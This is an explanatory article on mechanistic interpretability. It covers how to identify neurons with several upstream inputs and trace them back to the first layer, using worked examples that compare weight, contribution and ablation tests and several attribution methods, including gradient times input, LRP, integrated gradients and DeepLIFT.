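# Multimodal neurons: how to identify neurons with several upstream inputs and trace them to the first layer

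## When a neuron counts as multimodal

Here, a multimodal neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that receives substantial input from several units in earlier layers, each carrying different features of the data. For example, a neuron that responds to bycicles deep in an image classifier might take input from one earlier unit that detects wheels and another that detects handlebars. Researchers identify such a neuron by finding which upstream units drive it. They trace it by repeating this for each of those units, layer by layer, back to the first layer, whose weights act directly on the input. In a language model, the tracing ends at the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and activations.

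It is uncommon to call a neuron "multimodal" because it has several substantial upstream inputs. Most published work applies the word to a neuron that responds to one concept in different media, such as the CLIP neuron for Spider-Man that *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes. "Cross-modal" is a clearer name for that property, which is independent of the number of inputs. A neuron in an image-only network can draw on a dozen upstream units without being cross-modal, and a cross-modal neuron can copy one upstream unit that was already cross-modal. There is no agreed threshold for how many inputs count as "several" or how large an input must be to count as "substantial". Both depend on the measure and cut-off that an analyst picks.

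### The arithmetic of one neuron

Suppose a neuron reads from n upstream units with activations a₁ to aₙ. It multiplies each activation by a connecting weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias b. The result is the pre-activation z:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The simplest common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each product cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ is upstream unit i's contribution for that input.

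A neuron with three upstream connections need not be multimodal in any interesting sense, because one connection can supply most of its output. Feucht and Bau work through an example with upstream activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and no bias. The contributions are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the neuron outputs 0.666, and about nine tenths of that comes from the third unit.

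The weight between two neurons is harder to define in a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. Researchers usually call a whole filter a "neuron", although Feucht and Bau note that some prefer "channel" for the filter and use "neuron" for one position in its output. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights for each upstream channel, so "the weight" from that channel is a summary of nine numbers. The choice of summary matters because a kernel with large positive and large negative entries can have a large norm but a sum near zero.

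### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but admit that a satisfactory one is hard to give. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Both labels describe what a neuron responds to, whereas "multimodal" describes its upstream inputs. Much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up these two kinds of description.

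Superposition is the leading explanation of why polysemantic neurons exist. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, and with all features usually present, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (each usually absent), it stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles. For example, five unit directions spaced evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbour. A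 bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes this false reading. It also reduces the true reading to 0.69, which larger weights can restore. The scheme works well only if neighbouring features rarely occur together, because their interference adds up when they do.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have assumed sparse and uncorrelated features. Wheels and handlebars, for example, are correlated. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features along diagonal directions, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

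Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains much of what happens in large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes the early evidence for superposition to ordinary learning failures and weak tools. Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining evidence comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect additional, related patterns during training. For example, one neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors takes an intermediate view of transformers, the design behind current language models. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons, partly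 because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference.

### Three tests, and why they disagree

An analyst can look for large weights, for large contributions, or for a fall in activation when an upstream unit goes missing.

The weight test counts a neuron as multimodal if several upstream units connect to it with large weights. It takes little compute and needs no data, but weights have no natural scale. Because ReLU(10x) equals 10·ReLU(x), one can multiply an upstream ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights by ten, then divide all its outgoing weights by ten, without changing the network's output on any input. This makes the unit's weight into the neuron under study a tenth as large. A large weight also has no effect on realistic data if the upstream unit never fires on that data.

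An upstream unit passes the contribution test if wᵢaᵢ is large over real inputs. Rescaling does not affect the result, since the factor of ten cancels in the product, but the choice of inputs does. Most neurons of interest are inactive on most of a random sample, so the test gives little information about what makes them fire. Sampling their strongest activations helps with this but gives little information about weaker ones. A unit with the same high activation on every input also passes, even though it only works as an extra bias.

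For the ablation test, the analyst sets one upstream unit to zero, or to a baseline such as its average, and measures how far the neuron's activation drops. Feucht and Bau report an example of the general method from a scene classifier, where removing a single unit for snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. For a unit that feeds the neuron directly, the drop under zero-ablation has an exact form:

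Dᵢ = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − cᵢ)

If the neuron is active, this drop equals the smaller of cᵢ and z. The ablation test therefore agrees with the contribution test until a contribution exceeds the pre-activation. Beyond that point the drop stays at z, because an activation cannot fall below zero. If three upstream units each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −2, for example, the pre-activation is 1. Removing any one unit silences the neuron, so each unit appears to account for all of its activation, and the three drops add up to 3. Dividing the credit among the units requires an attribution rule.

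The tests can give opposite results on an inactive neuron. Another neuron in Feucht and Bau's example has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 from the same three upstream units. Its contributions are −0.666, −1.8 and −0.552, so its pre-activation is −3.018 and it outputs zero. It passes the weight test and, if only magnitude counts, the contribution test. But it fails the ablation test, because removing any one of the three units leaves two others that are enough to keep the pre-activation negative and the output at zero.

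Ablation results also depend on the baseline. If the analyst replaces a unit that is always active at the same level with its average instead of zero, the neuron's activation doesn't change, so the unit fails the ablation test despite passing the contribution test. The two tests can also give different results when the upstream unit is several layers back, because ablation measures the combined effect of every path from that unit to the neuron, including paths that cancel one another, while a contribution covers only a direct connection.

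No single test should define a multimodal neuron. Weights help identify candidate upstream inputs, contributions show which candidates matter on given model inputs, and ablation checks whether the neuron's activation depends on them.

### An effective number of inputs

It helps to have a number for how widely a neuron's input is spread. One option is

N = (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

where each cᵢ is either a weight or a contribution. If one unit supplies everything, N is 1. If k units supply equal amounts and the rest nothing, N is k. Survey statisticians use the same formula to compute an effective sample size. For neurons it is an illustration and no kind of standard. In Feucht and Bau's first neuron N is about 1.65 when calculated from weights and 1.25 when calculated from contributions, since the unit with the largest weight also happened to be the most active.

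The formula ignores signs, so two inputs that cancel exactly count as two. It is also sensitive to long tails. Suppose one unit contributes 10 and a thousand others contribute 0.1 each. The contributions add up to 110, as do their squares, so N is 110. That is defensible because the small contributions together are ten times as large as the big one. But nobody could trace 110 separate causes, and only the unit that contributes 10 stands out. An analyst who discards everything below some cut-off gets N = 1 from the same neuron. Some evidence suggests that this sort of pruning does little damage to large models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.9%. But a weak activation can still make a large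 contribution through a large weight, so the result does not justify any particular cut-off for a particular neuron.

N also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after applying the formula. If two upstream units each contribute 1 on half of the inputs and never fire together, N is 1 on every input. If the analyst first averages the contributions over all inputs and then applies the formula, N is 2. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them indicates that the neuron has two upstream inputs but uses them one at a time.

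### Connections are not features

N counts connections, so it can overstate or understate the number of features a neuron receives. It overstates the number when several upstream units carry the same feature. Feucht and Bau recount that researchers studying an image-generating network had to zero out twenty units that seemed to correspond to trees to remove more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches. A later neuron that read equally from those twenty units would have N = 20 but quite possibly receive only one feature. N understates the number when a neuron reads from a single polysemantic unit, because that one connection may carry wheels on one input and cats on another.

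To count features, suppose that each upstream activation is a weighted sum of features, aᵢ = mᵢ₁f₁ + mᵢ₂f₂ + …, where fⱼ is the strength of feature j and mᵢⱼ is how strongly unit i responds to it. Substituting this into the neuron's arithmetic gives each feature an effective weight:

vⱼ = w₁m₁ⱼ + w₂m₂ⱼ + … + wₙmₙⱼ

Now suppose unit A responds equally to wheels and cats, unit B responds only to cats, and a neuron takes input from A with weight +1 and from B with weight −1. The cat terms cancel, leaving an effective weight of 1 for wheels and 0 for cats, so the neuron detects only wheels. It still has two equally large connections, one of them from a polysemantic unit, and a picture of a cat produces a large contribution through each without activating the neuron. Every count of connections therefore gives two, although the neuron responds to one feature.

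The calculation assumes the features are known. Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect features to combine roughly linearly, as the formula requires. But under superposition there are more features than units, so the activations alone do not determine the feature strengths. Recovering the strengths requires a further assumption, usually that few features are present at once.

### Alternatives, conjunctions and unrelated features

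After identifying the features, we still need to determine how the neuron combines them. For example, two neurons could each read features A and B with weights of 1 and differ only in their bias.

| Features present | Output with bias 0 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The features are alternatives when the bias is 0, since either one makes the neuron fire, and form a conjunction when the bias is −1, since both are required. Weights, contributions and N are identical for the two neurons on every row, so they can't be distinguished without taking the bias into account. In general, two positive contributions form a conjunction when their sum exceeds the threshold set by a negative bias but neither does on its own. This holds only within a range of activations, since A alone would fire the neuron with a bias of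 −1 if it reached a strength of 2.5.

Ablation can distinguish a neuron that needs both features, A and B, from one that responds to either. When both features are present, removing A stops the first neuron from firing but only halves the second neuron's output. An analyst who removed one feature at a time and checked only whether the second neuron still fired would conclude that it needed neither, and miss that removing both stops it from firing. Testing for alternative inputs therefore requires ablating them together.

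A conjunction neuron is multimodal but can still be monosemantic. For example, a neuron that fires only when wheels and handlebars appear together has two inputs but responds to one thing, a bicycle. A neuron that fires for either of two inputs can also be monosemantic. If it fires for a left profile or a right profile, the single feature it responds to is a profile.

The third possibility is that A and B are unrelated features that share a neuron. Such a neuron fires for either feature alone, as a neuron with alternatives does, so arithmetic is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The difference is whether A and B are versions of one thing, which the weights do not record.

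The most famous polysemantic neuron shows how hard that judgement can be. It belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped to make it famous, now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes suppress it. This is decent evidence for the V-shape interpretation, since "cats and cars" would not predict a response to flames, but it does not rule out the older description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V is what they share. IBTimes UK also reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability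 research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The objection affects estimates of how many neurons are multimodal. Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative activations taken separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions that the two figures measure different things, and Cammarata concedes that the share depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as "one thing". Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of features turn out to respond to only one. A neuron in one frontier language model fired on "pr" and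 also on strings of encoded web addresses, which contained "pr" words when decoded. However, a general enough description can cover almost any pair of features, so a proposed common feature should have to predict new inputs that fire the neuron and similar-looking ones that do not.

One can also look at what the neuron's output does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, that promotes the word "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by its inputs, which are unrelated, but its output does one job, which either input can trigger. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This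 is a weaker claim than monosemanticity, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Tigges and colleagues trace both the upstream neurons that drive a neuron and the downstream neurons that use its output, then group the neuron's uses into "modes". Most of the neurons they studied had one mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. The number of modes can differ from the number of inputs. A conjunction of five upstream units can be a single mode, and two units that fire the neuron on separate occasions, for separate purposes, can be two modes.

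## A small network traced by hand

The wheels-and-cats example can be extended into a complete network that is small enough to trace by hand. This is an invented example, and its inputs are already features, whereas a real image classifier starts from pixels. Each input has a strength from 0 to 1: x₁ stands for handlebars, x₂ for wheels and x₃ for cats. Three units in the first layer feed one neuron, m, in the second:

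h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃)

m = ReLU(h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 0.8h₃ + b)

The neuron m takes input from three units. h₁ responds to handlebars, h₂ responds equally to wheels and cats, and h₃ responds to cats. Their weights are 1, 0.8 and −0.8 respectively, so N, the effective number of inputs, is 2.6² / 2.28, or about 3.0. For a picture with handlebars and wheels but no cat, written (1,1,0), the contributions are 1, 0.8 and 0, and N is 1.8² / 1.64, or about 2.0. For a picture with handlebars alone, (1,0,0), only h₁ contributes, so N is 1. An analyst has to go back one more layer to find out which features m responds to.

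### Multiplying weights along each path

This network has four paths, each running from one input through one hidden unit to m. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

| Path | Product of weights |
|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → m | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → m | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| x₃ → h₂ → m | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| x₃ → h₃ → m | 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8 |

Adding the paths that start at the same input gives total weights of 1 for handlebars, 0.8 for wheels and 0 for cats. Because the inputs are never negative, the first-layer ReLUs pass everything through unchanged, and the network reduces to m = ReLU(x₁ + 0.8x₂ + b), where the cat input has no effect.

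An analyst who followed only h₂ would wrongly conclude that cats drive m as strongly as wheels do. Looking only at excitatory (positive) connections makes this mistake easy.

Two ablations confirm the trace. With b = 0 and all three features present, m outputs 1 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 1.8. Setting x₃ to 0 leaves the output at 1.8, as expected from its total weight of 0. Setting h₃ to 0 instead raises the output to 2.6, because h₃ no longer cancels x₃'s contribution through h₂. Ablating x₃ alone would not have shown whether it had two cancelling paths to m or none.

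The general formula appears in the work of Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For any unit c and any earlier unit i,

∂c/∂i = sum over all paths from i to c of (product of weights × product of f′(z))

where f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at each unit along the path. For ReLU the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so a path counts only when every unit on it is active. Nobody lists the paths in practice. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has a billion of them between one input and one output. Instead, the analyst runs the network forward to see which units are on, gives the target a value of 1, and works backwards. Each unit that is on receives the sum of the values above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This is ordinary backpropagation,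 and it costs one forward and one backward pass however many inputs there are.

The formula covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but not units that multiply activations together, such as those in a transformer's attention layers. Researchers have used a simpler product, called expanded weights, to trace connections in InceptionV1.

The cancellation also depends on the inputs staying positive. If x₂ is 1 and x₃ is −1, h₂ and h₃ are both off, and the negative cat signal removes the 0.8 that the wheels would have contributed. Real first-layer inputs are often negative because programmers usually centre pixel values around zero.

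### The same paths with a different bias

The bias b has not mattered so far, but, as in the earlier two-feature example, it determines whether m detects alternatives or a conjunction.

| Features present | Output with b = −0.5 | Output with b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Handlebars only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wheels only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Handlebars and wheels | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Cat only | 0 | 0 |

With b = −0.5, m fires if either handlebars or wheels are present, and with b = −1.2 it fires only if both are. All four path products are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to report the bias alongside them.

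In the table, the output and its slope are both 0 on (1,0,0) with b = −1.2, so a backward pass from the output assigns 0 to every input. Starting the pass from the pre-activation avoids this. The handlebars contribute 1 and the bias subtracts 1.2, which leaves the neuron 0.2 short of firing. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also recommends starting from the pre-activation when a network ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output is 0.5 when its input is 0.

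### A threshold that lets part of the signal through

Now give the cat detector a threshold, so that it ignores weak evidence of cats:

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − 0.5)

With b still at 0, the input (1,0,1), which has handlebars and a cat, makes the first-layer units output 1, 1 and 0.5, so m outputs 1 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Without the cat, m would output 1.

The extra 0.4 arises because h₃ stays off until x₃ reaches 0.5. As x₃ rises from 0 to 0.5, h₃ does not offset the increase through h₂, so m climbs from 1 to 1.4. Above 0.5, each increase in x₃ adds as much to m through h₂ as it subtracts through h₃, so m stays at 1.4.

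How much credit the cat gets for the output depends on which change we consider. Making the cat slightly fainter would not affect the output, but removing the cat would change it by 0.4. The main attribution methods differ in which of these effects they measure, and they differ most in how they treat the bias of −0.5 inside h₃.

### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it:

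Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

The slope is the path sum calculated earlier, so the method adds no computation to the backward pass. On the input (1,0,1), every first-layer unit is on. The slopes for handlebars, wheels and cat are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their credits are 1, 0 and 0. Wheels get no credit because they are absent.

These add up to 1, but the output is 1.4. The missing 0.4 comes from the bias of h₃. Treated as another input, this bias has a value of −0.5 and a slope of −0.8, the weight from h₃ to m, so its credit is (−0.5) × (−0.8) = +0.4. In any ReLU network, the credits of the inputs and all the biases add up exactly to the output of an active neuron.

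That sum is correct but misleading, since the bias cannot produce the 0.4 by itself. On (1,0,0), which has no cat, h₃ is off and its bias has no effect on m. The extra output requires both the cat and the threshold, but this method assigns all of it to the threshold.

It also makes the credit jump. As x₃ approaches 0.5 from below, the cat's credit rises smoothly to 0.4. Just above 0.5 it falls to 0, although m does not jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a starker example with one ReLU whose bias is −10. Below x = 10, x and the bias both receive 0 credit. Just above 10, x receives slightly more than 10 and the bias receives −10, although the output is close to zero.

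Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zero input as its reference point. The method extends the slope at the present input in a straight line back to zero. This gives the right answer if no unit switches on or off along the way, but in this network h₃ does switch.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and shares it out one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation constraint: the relevance scores in every layer should add up to the same total. Many rules satisfy that constraint, including some that are plainly unhelpful, such as one that gives every input the same sign as the output. Their basic rule passes relevance from unit j down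 to unit i in proportion to i's contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the pre-activation of unit j, including its bias. Each lower unit sums what it receives from all the units above it.

On (1,0,1), the neuron m's starting relevance and pre-activation are both 1.4, so each first-layer unit receives relevance equal to its contribution: 1 for h₁, 0.8 for h₂ and −0.4 for h₃. All of h₁'s relevance goes to handlebars, and all of h₂'s goes to the cat because there are no wheels. The pre-activation of h₃ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the cat's share is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and it receives 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The cat's total relevance is therefore 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

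The share of 2 comes from the bias. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of unit j together receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and that the bias absorbs or injects the difference. For h₃ the factor is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2, so h₃ holds −0.4 but passes down −0.8, leaving +0.4 with the bias. They also allow analysts to redistribute this difference among the unit's inputs. The cat is the only input of h₃, so it would get the whole 0.4, and its total would be 0.4 instead of 0.

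The basic rule and gradient times input agree because, if they match in one layer, they also match in the layer below. Suppose that the relevance of every unit in some layer equals its activation times its slope, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. If unit j is on, then aⱼ = zⱼ, and the rule passes down aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Adding over all j gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ, which is unit i's activation times its own slope. The pattern holds at the output, so it holds in every layer below. *Not Just a Black Box* showed this for networks with piecewise linear activations when the calculation includes the biases, and Ancona and colleagues proved it again within a framework that covers several other methods. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) generalised it to a family of methods that apply a linear approximation at each layer, provided their reference points do not shift with the layer's input. The paper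 presents this as a problem for that family, which was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

The equivalence depends on ReLU. For other activation functions, the basic rule replaces the slope with the ratio f(z)/z, which can become very large near z = 0 if f(0) is not 0. Ancona and colleagues found that the version of LRP they tested failed to give meaningful results with sigmoid and softplus (a smooth approximation of ReLU), and they suspect these large ratios are the cause. That version adds a small constant ε to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but Bach and colleagues note that the constant also absorbs some relevance.

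Another variant weights positive and negative contributions separately. If the weight on negative contributions is zero, the rule ignores inhibition. In the original network, before h₃ had a threshold, the input (1,0,1) with b = 0 gives an output of 1. The positive contributions are 1 from h₁ and 0.8 from h₂, so h₂ receives 0.8/1.8 of the output and passes all of it to the cat. The cat therefore gets a credit of about 0.44, although it has no effect in this network. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues cite evidence in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this variant's attributions can stay the same even after the network's weights are randomised. Analysts who use LRP to trace a neuron, or to cluster relevance scores as later work on ResNet-50 does, should therefore say which rule they used and how they treated the bias.

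### Integrated gradients

The slope at (1,0,1) leaves out what happened while x₃ was below 0.5. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂m/∂xᵢ along the line

The line from a baseline of all zeros to (1,0,1) passes through the points (α,0,α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The neuron h₃ is off for the first half of the line, where the slope for the cat is 0.8, and on for the second half, where the slope is 0. The cat's credit is the average slope, 0.4. The slope for handlebars is 1 throughout, so their credit is 1, and the two credits add up to 1.4.

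The attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The bias gets no attribution because it is the same at both ends of the line. It only affects where h₃ switches on.

Averaging the slope takes extra compute and requires choosing a baseline, the point where the line starts. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network to approximate the average, compared with one for gradient times input. If the baseline is (0,0,0.5), a faint cat, h₃ is on along the whole line, so the slope for the cat is 0 throughout and the cat gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image. But a black image is not always a natural way to represent a feature's absence, especially for a neuron deep in the network that responds to dark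 shapes.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, gives the same figure in one backward pass after a forward pass on the reference input. It replaces each unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its pre-activation. Between the zero baseline and (1,0,1), the pre-activation of h₃ rises by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, and its output rises by 0.5. The path through h₃ therefore contributes 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4, and the cat's total is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

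### Where the larger answers part ways

The methods agree on 0.4 only because b is 0. With b = −0.5, the output on (1,0,1) falls to 0.9, and the methods no longer agree. The table also includes the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of adding each input over all possible orders of adding them.

| Method | Handlebars | Cat | Total for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
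| Basic LRP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Ablation of one input | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

Under integrated gradients, m stays off until 1.8α exceeds 0.5, at α = 5/18, or about 0.28. The cat earns credit only between that point and α = 0.5, where h₃ switches on, so its credit is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.28), or about 0.18. Ablation removes the cat but keeps the handlebars at full strength, so m never switches off and the drop is the full 0.4. The Shapley value averages that drop with the cat's effect when it is added first. A cat alone gives a pre-activation of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which isn't enough to fire m, so that effect is 0 and the cat's credit is half of 0.4, or 0.2. DeepLIFT scales all the credits down by the same factor, 0.9/1.4.

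None of these results is an error, and the final ReLU causes all of them. If the analyst traces the pre-activation instead of the output, integrated gradients, the Shapley value, DeepLIFT and ablation all give 0.4 again, with b listed as a separate term. The pre-activation is usually the better target for identifying what feeds a neuron, because it separates the effect of the upstream signals from whether the neuron fires.

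Some researchers have tried to settle the choice with axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients treats symmetric inputs symmetrically. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms. Even a sound uniqueness proof would leave the choice of axioms open. For min(x₁, x₂), a kind of conjunction, at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call a preference between the two somewhat subjective.

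"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" objects that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This matters a good deal when explaining a prediction, but less here, because which upstream units carry the cat signal to m depends on how the network implements the function.

### Ablation as a check on the trace

Ablation assumes less than any backward rule. For an input, the drop is:

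Dᵢ = m(x) − m(x with xᵢ set to 0)

Removal takes more compute as the number of things to remove grows, since each needs its own forward pass. Ancona and colleagues mention one method of this type that can take hours for a single image. Khakzar and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of removing a neuron by multiplying its activation by its slope. In the invented network with b = 0, this shortcut works for h₃. The product is 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4, and removing h₃ does raise m by 0.4. The shortcut fails for x₃, where it predicts no change but m actually drops by 0.4. A sensible compromise is to rank candidates with a backward pass, then run forward passes for the ones that matter to the conclusion, including a few that scored zero.

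Ablating one input at a time can miss inputs that substitute for each other, like the alternative features earlier, and so can measuring slopes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, removing either leaves the output unchanged, and the slopes are zero, so both inputs appear irrelevant under either method. In real images, the result of ablation also depends on how much the analyst removes at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, ablation picked out the main subject only when the squares were large.

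Removing an inhibitory unit can also switch on neurons that were off. In the original network with b = −0.5, the contributions to m cancel when the input shows only a cat, so m is off. Setting h₃ to 0 raises the pre-activation to 0.8 − 0.5, so m activates at 0.3. This is useful evidence of a hidden path, but it does not show that m normally takes part in the network's response to cats.

Khakzar and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in VGG-16, an image classifier, when they looked for the smallest set of neurons that would preserve the network's response to an image. They wrote a pruning algorithm designed to find bad solutions. It kept 10% of the neurons, and about 69% of those had been inactive on the original image and became active only because of the pruning. With a published pruning method, started from its standard settings, the figure was still about 8%. So even if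 the output stays the same after heavy ablation, the remaining neurons may not be the ones that originally produced it.

Ablation can also leave a network processing unfamiliar values. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a picture with some pixels altered may look like nothing in the training data, and that the output may drop for that reason alone. The invented network has no training data, so its ablations don't have this problem. In a trained network, it helps to repeat the test with a second baseline, such as the average activation.

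### A trace holds only within its linear region

The split between the methods that give the cat no credit and those that give it some comes from one event, h₃ switching on at x₃ = 0.5. On either side of it the network is a plain weighted sum. While m is active:

| Range of x₃ | On/off states of h₁, h₂, h₃, m | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.8x₃ + b |
| Above 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.4 + b |

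The cat input has a weight of 0.8 in the lower region and 0 in the upper one. Its contribution from the lower region becomes a constant of 0.4 in the upper region, so gradient times input and basic LRP assign it to the bias. Integrated gradients averages the weights over the regions that its line crosses.

In every ReLU network, once the on/off state of each unit is fixed, each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds a constant, so several layers in a row are equivalent to a single such step. A trace made from weight products is therefore exact inside the region of inputs where those states stay the same, and may be wrong outside it. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call these regions polytopes, after their flat-sided shapes, and label each with its list of on/off states, a "spline code". The four neurons here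 allow at most 16 codes, but the number of polytopes generally grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network has too many to trace one by one.

Black and colleagues argue that neighbouring regions should have similar weights unless some weights are unusually large, because crossing a boundary switches only one neuron. The invented network illustrates the exception, since m has so few inputs that switching h₃ removes the cat's whole effect. In a neuron with hundreds of small inputs, switching one would rarely matter as much.

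Scaling an input directly tests whether a trace carries over to other inputs. If the invented network were a plain weighted sum without biases, doubling the input would double the output. With b = 0, the input (0.5,0,0.5) gives 0.9, but (1,0,1) gives 1.4 instead of 1.8. Black and colleagues ran a similar test on InceptionV1 by multiplying a hidden layer's activations by a constant. This keeps the direction of the activations the same, so on the simplest view of features as directions, it should change only the features' intensity. But the prediction changed too. For instance, after they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The new class was often related to the old one, but not always.

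They had expected such changes where the activations crossed many polytope boundaries, but the results only partly supported this. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, so scaling the activations down crossed many of them. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer, yet the network's prediction still changed. They concluded that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

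A prediction can also change within one region because of the constants. Suppose two classes have scores of 3s and 2s + 1, where s is the scale. The second class wins when s is below 1 and the first wins when s is above 1, with no neuron switching on or off. The bias terms that complicated the attribution of the cat may therefore account for some of the changes at large scales, although Black and colleagues did not test this.

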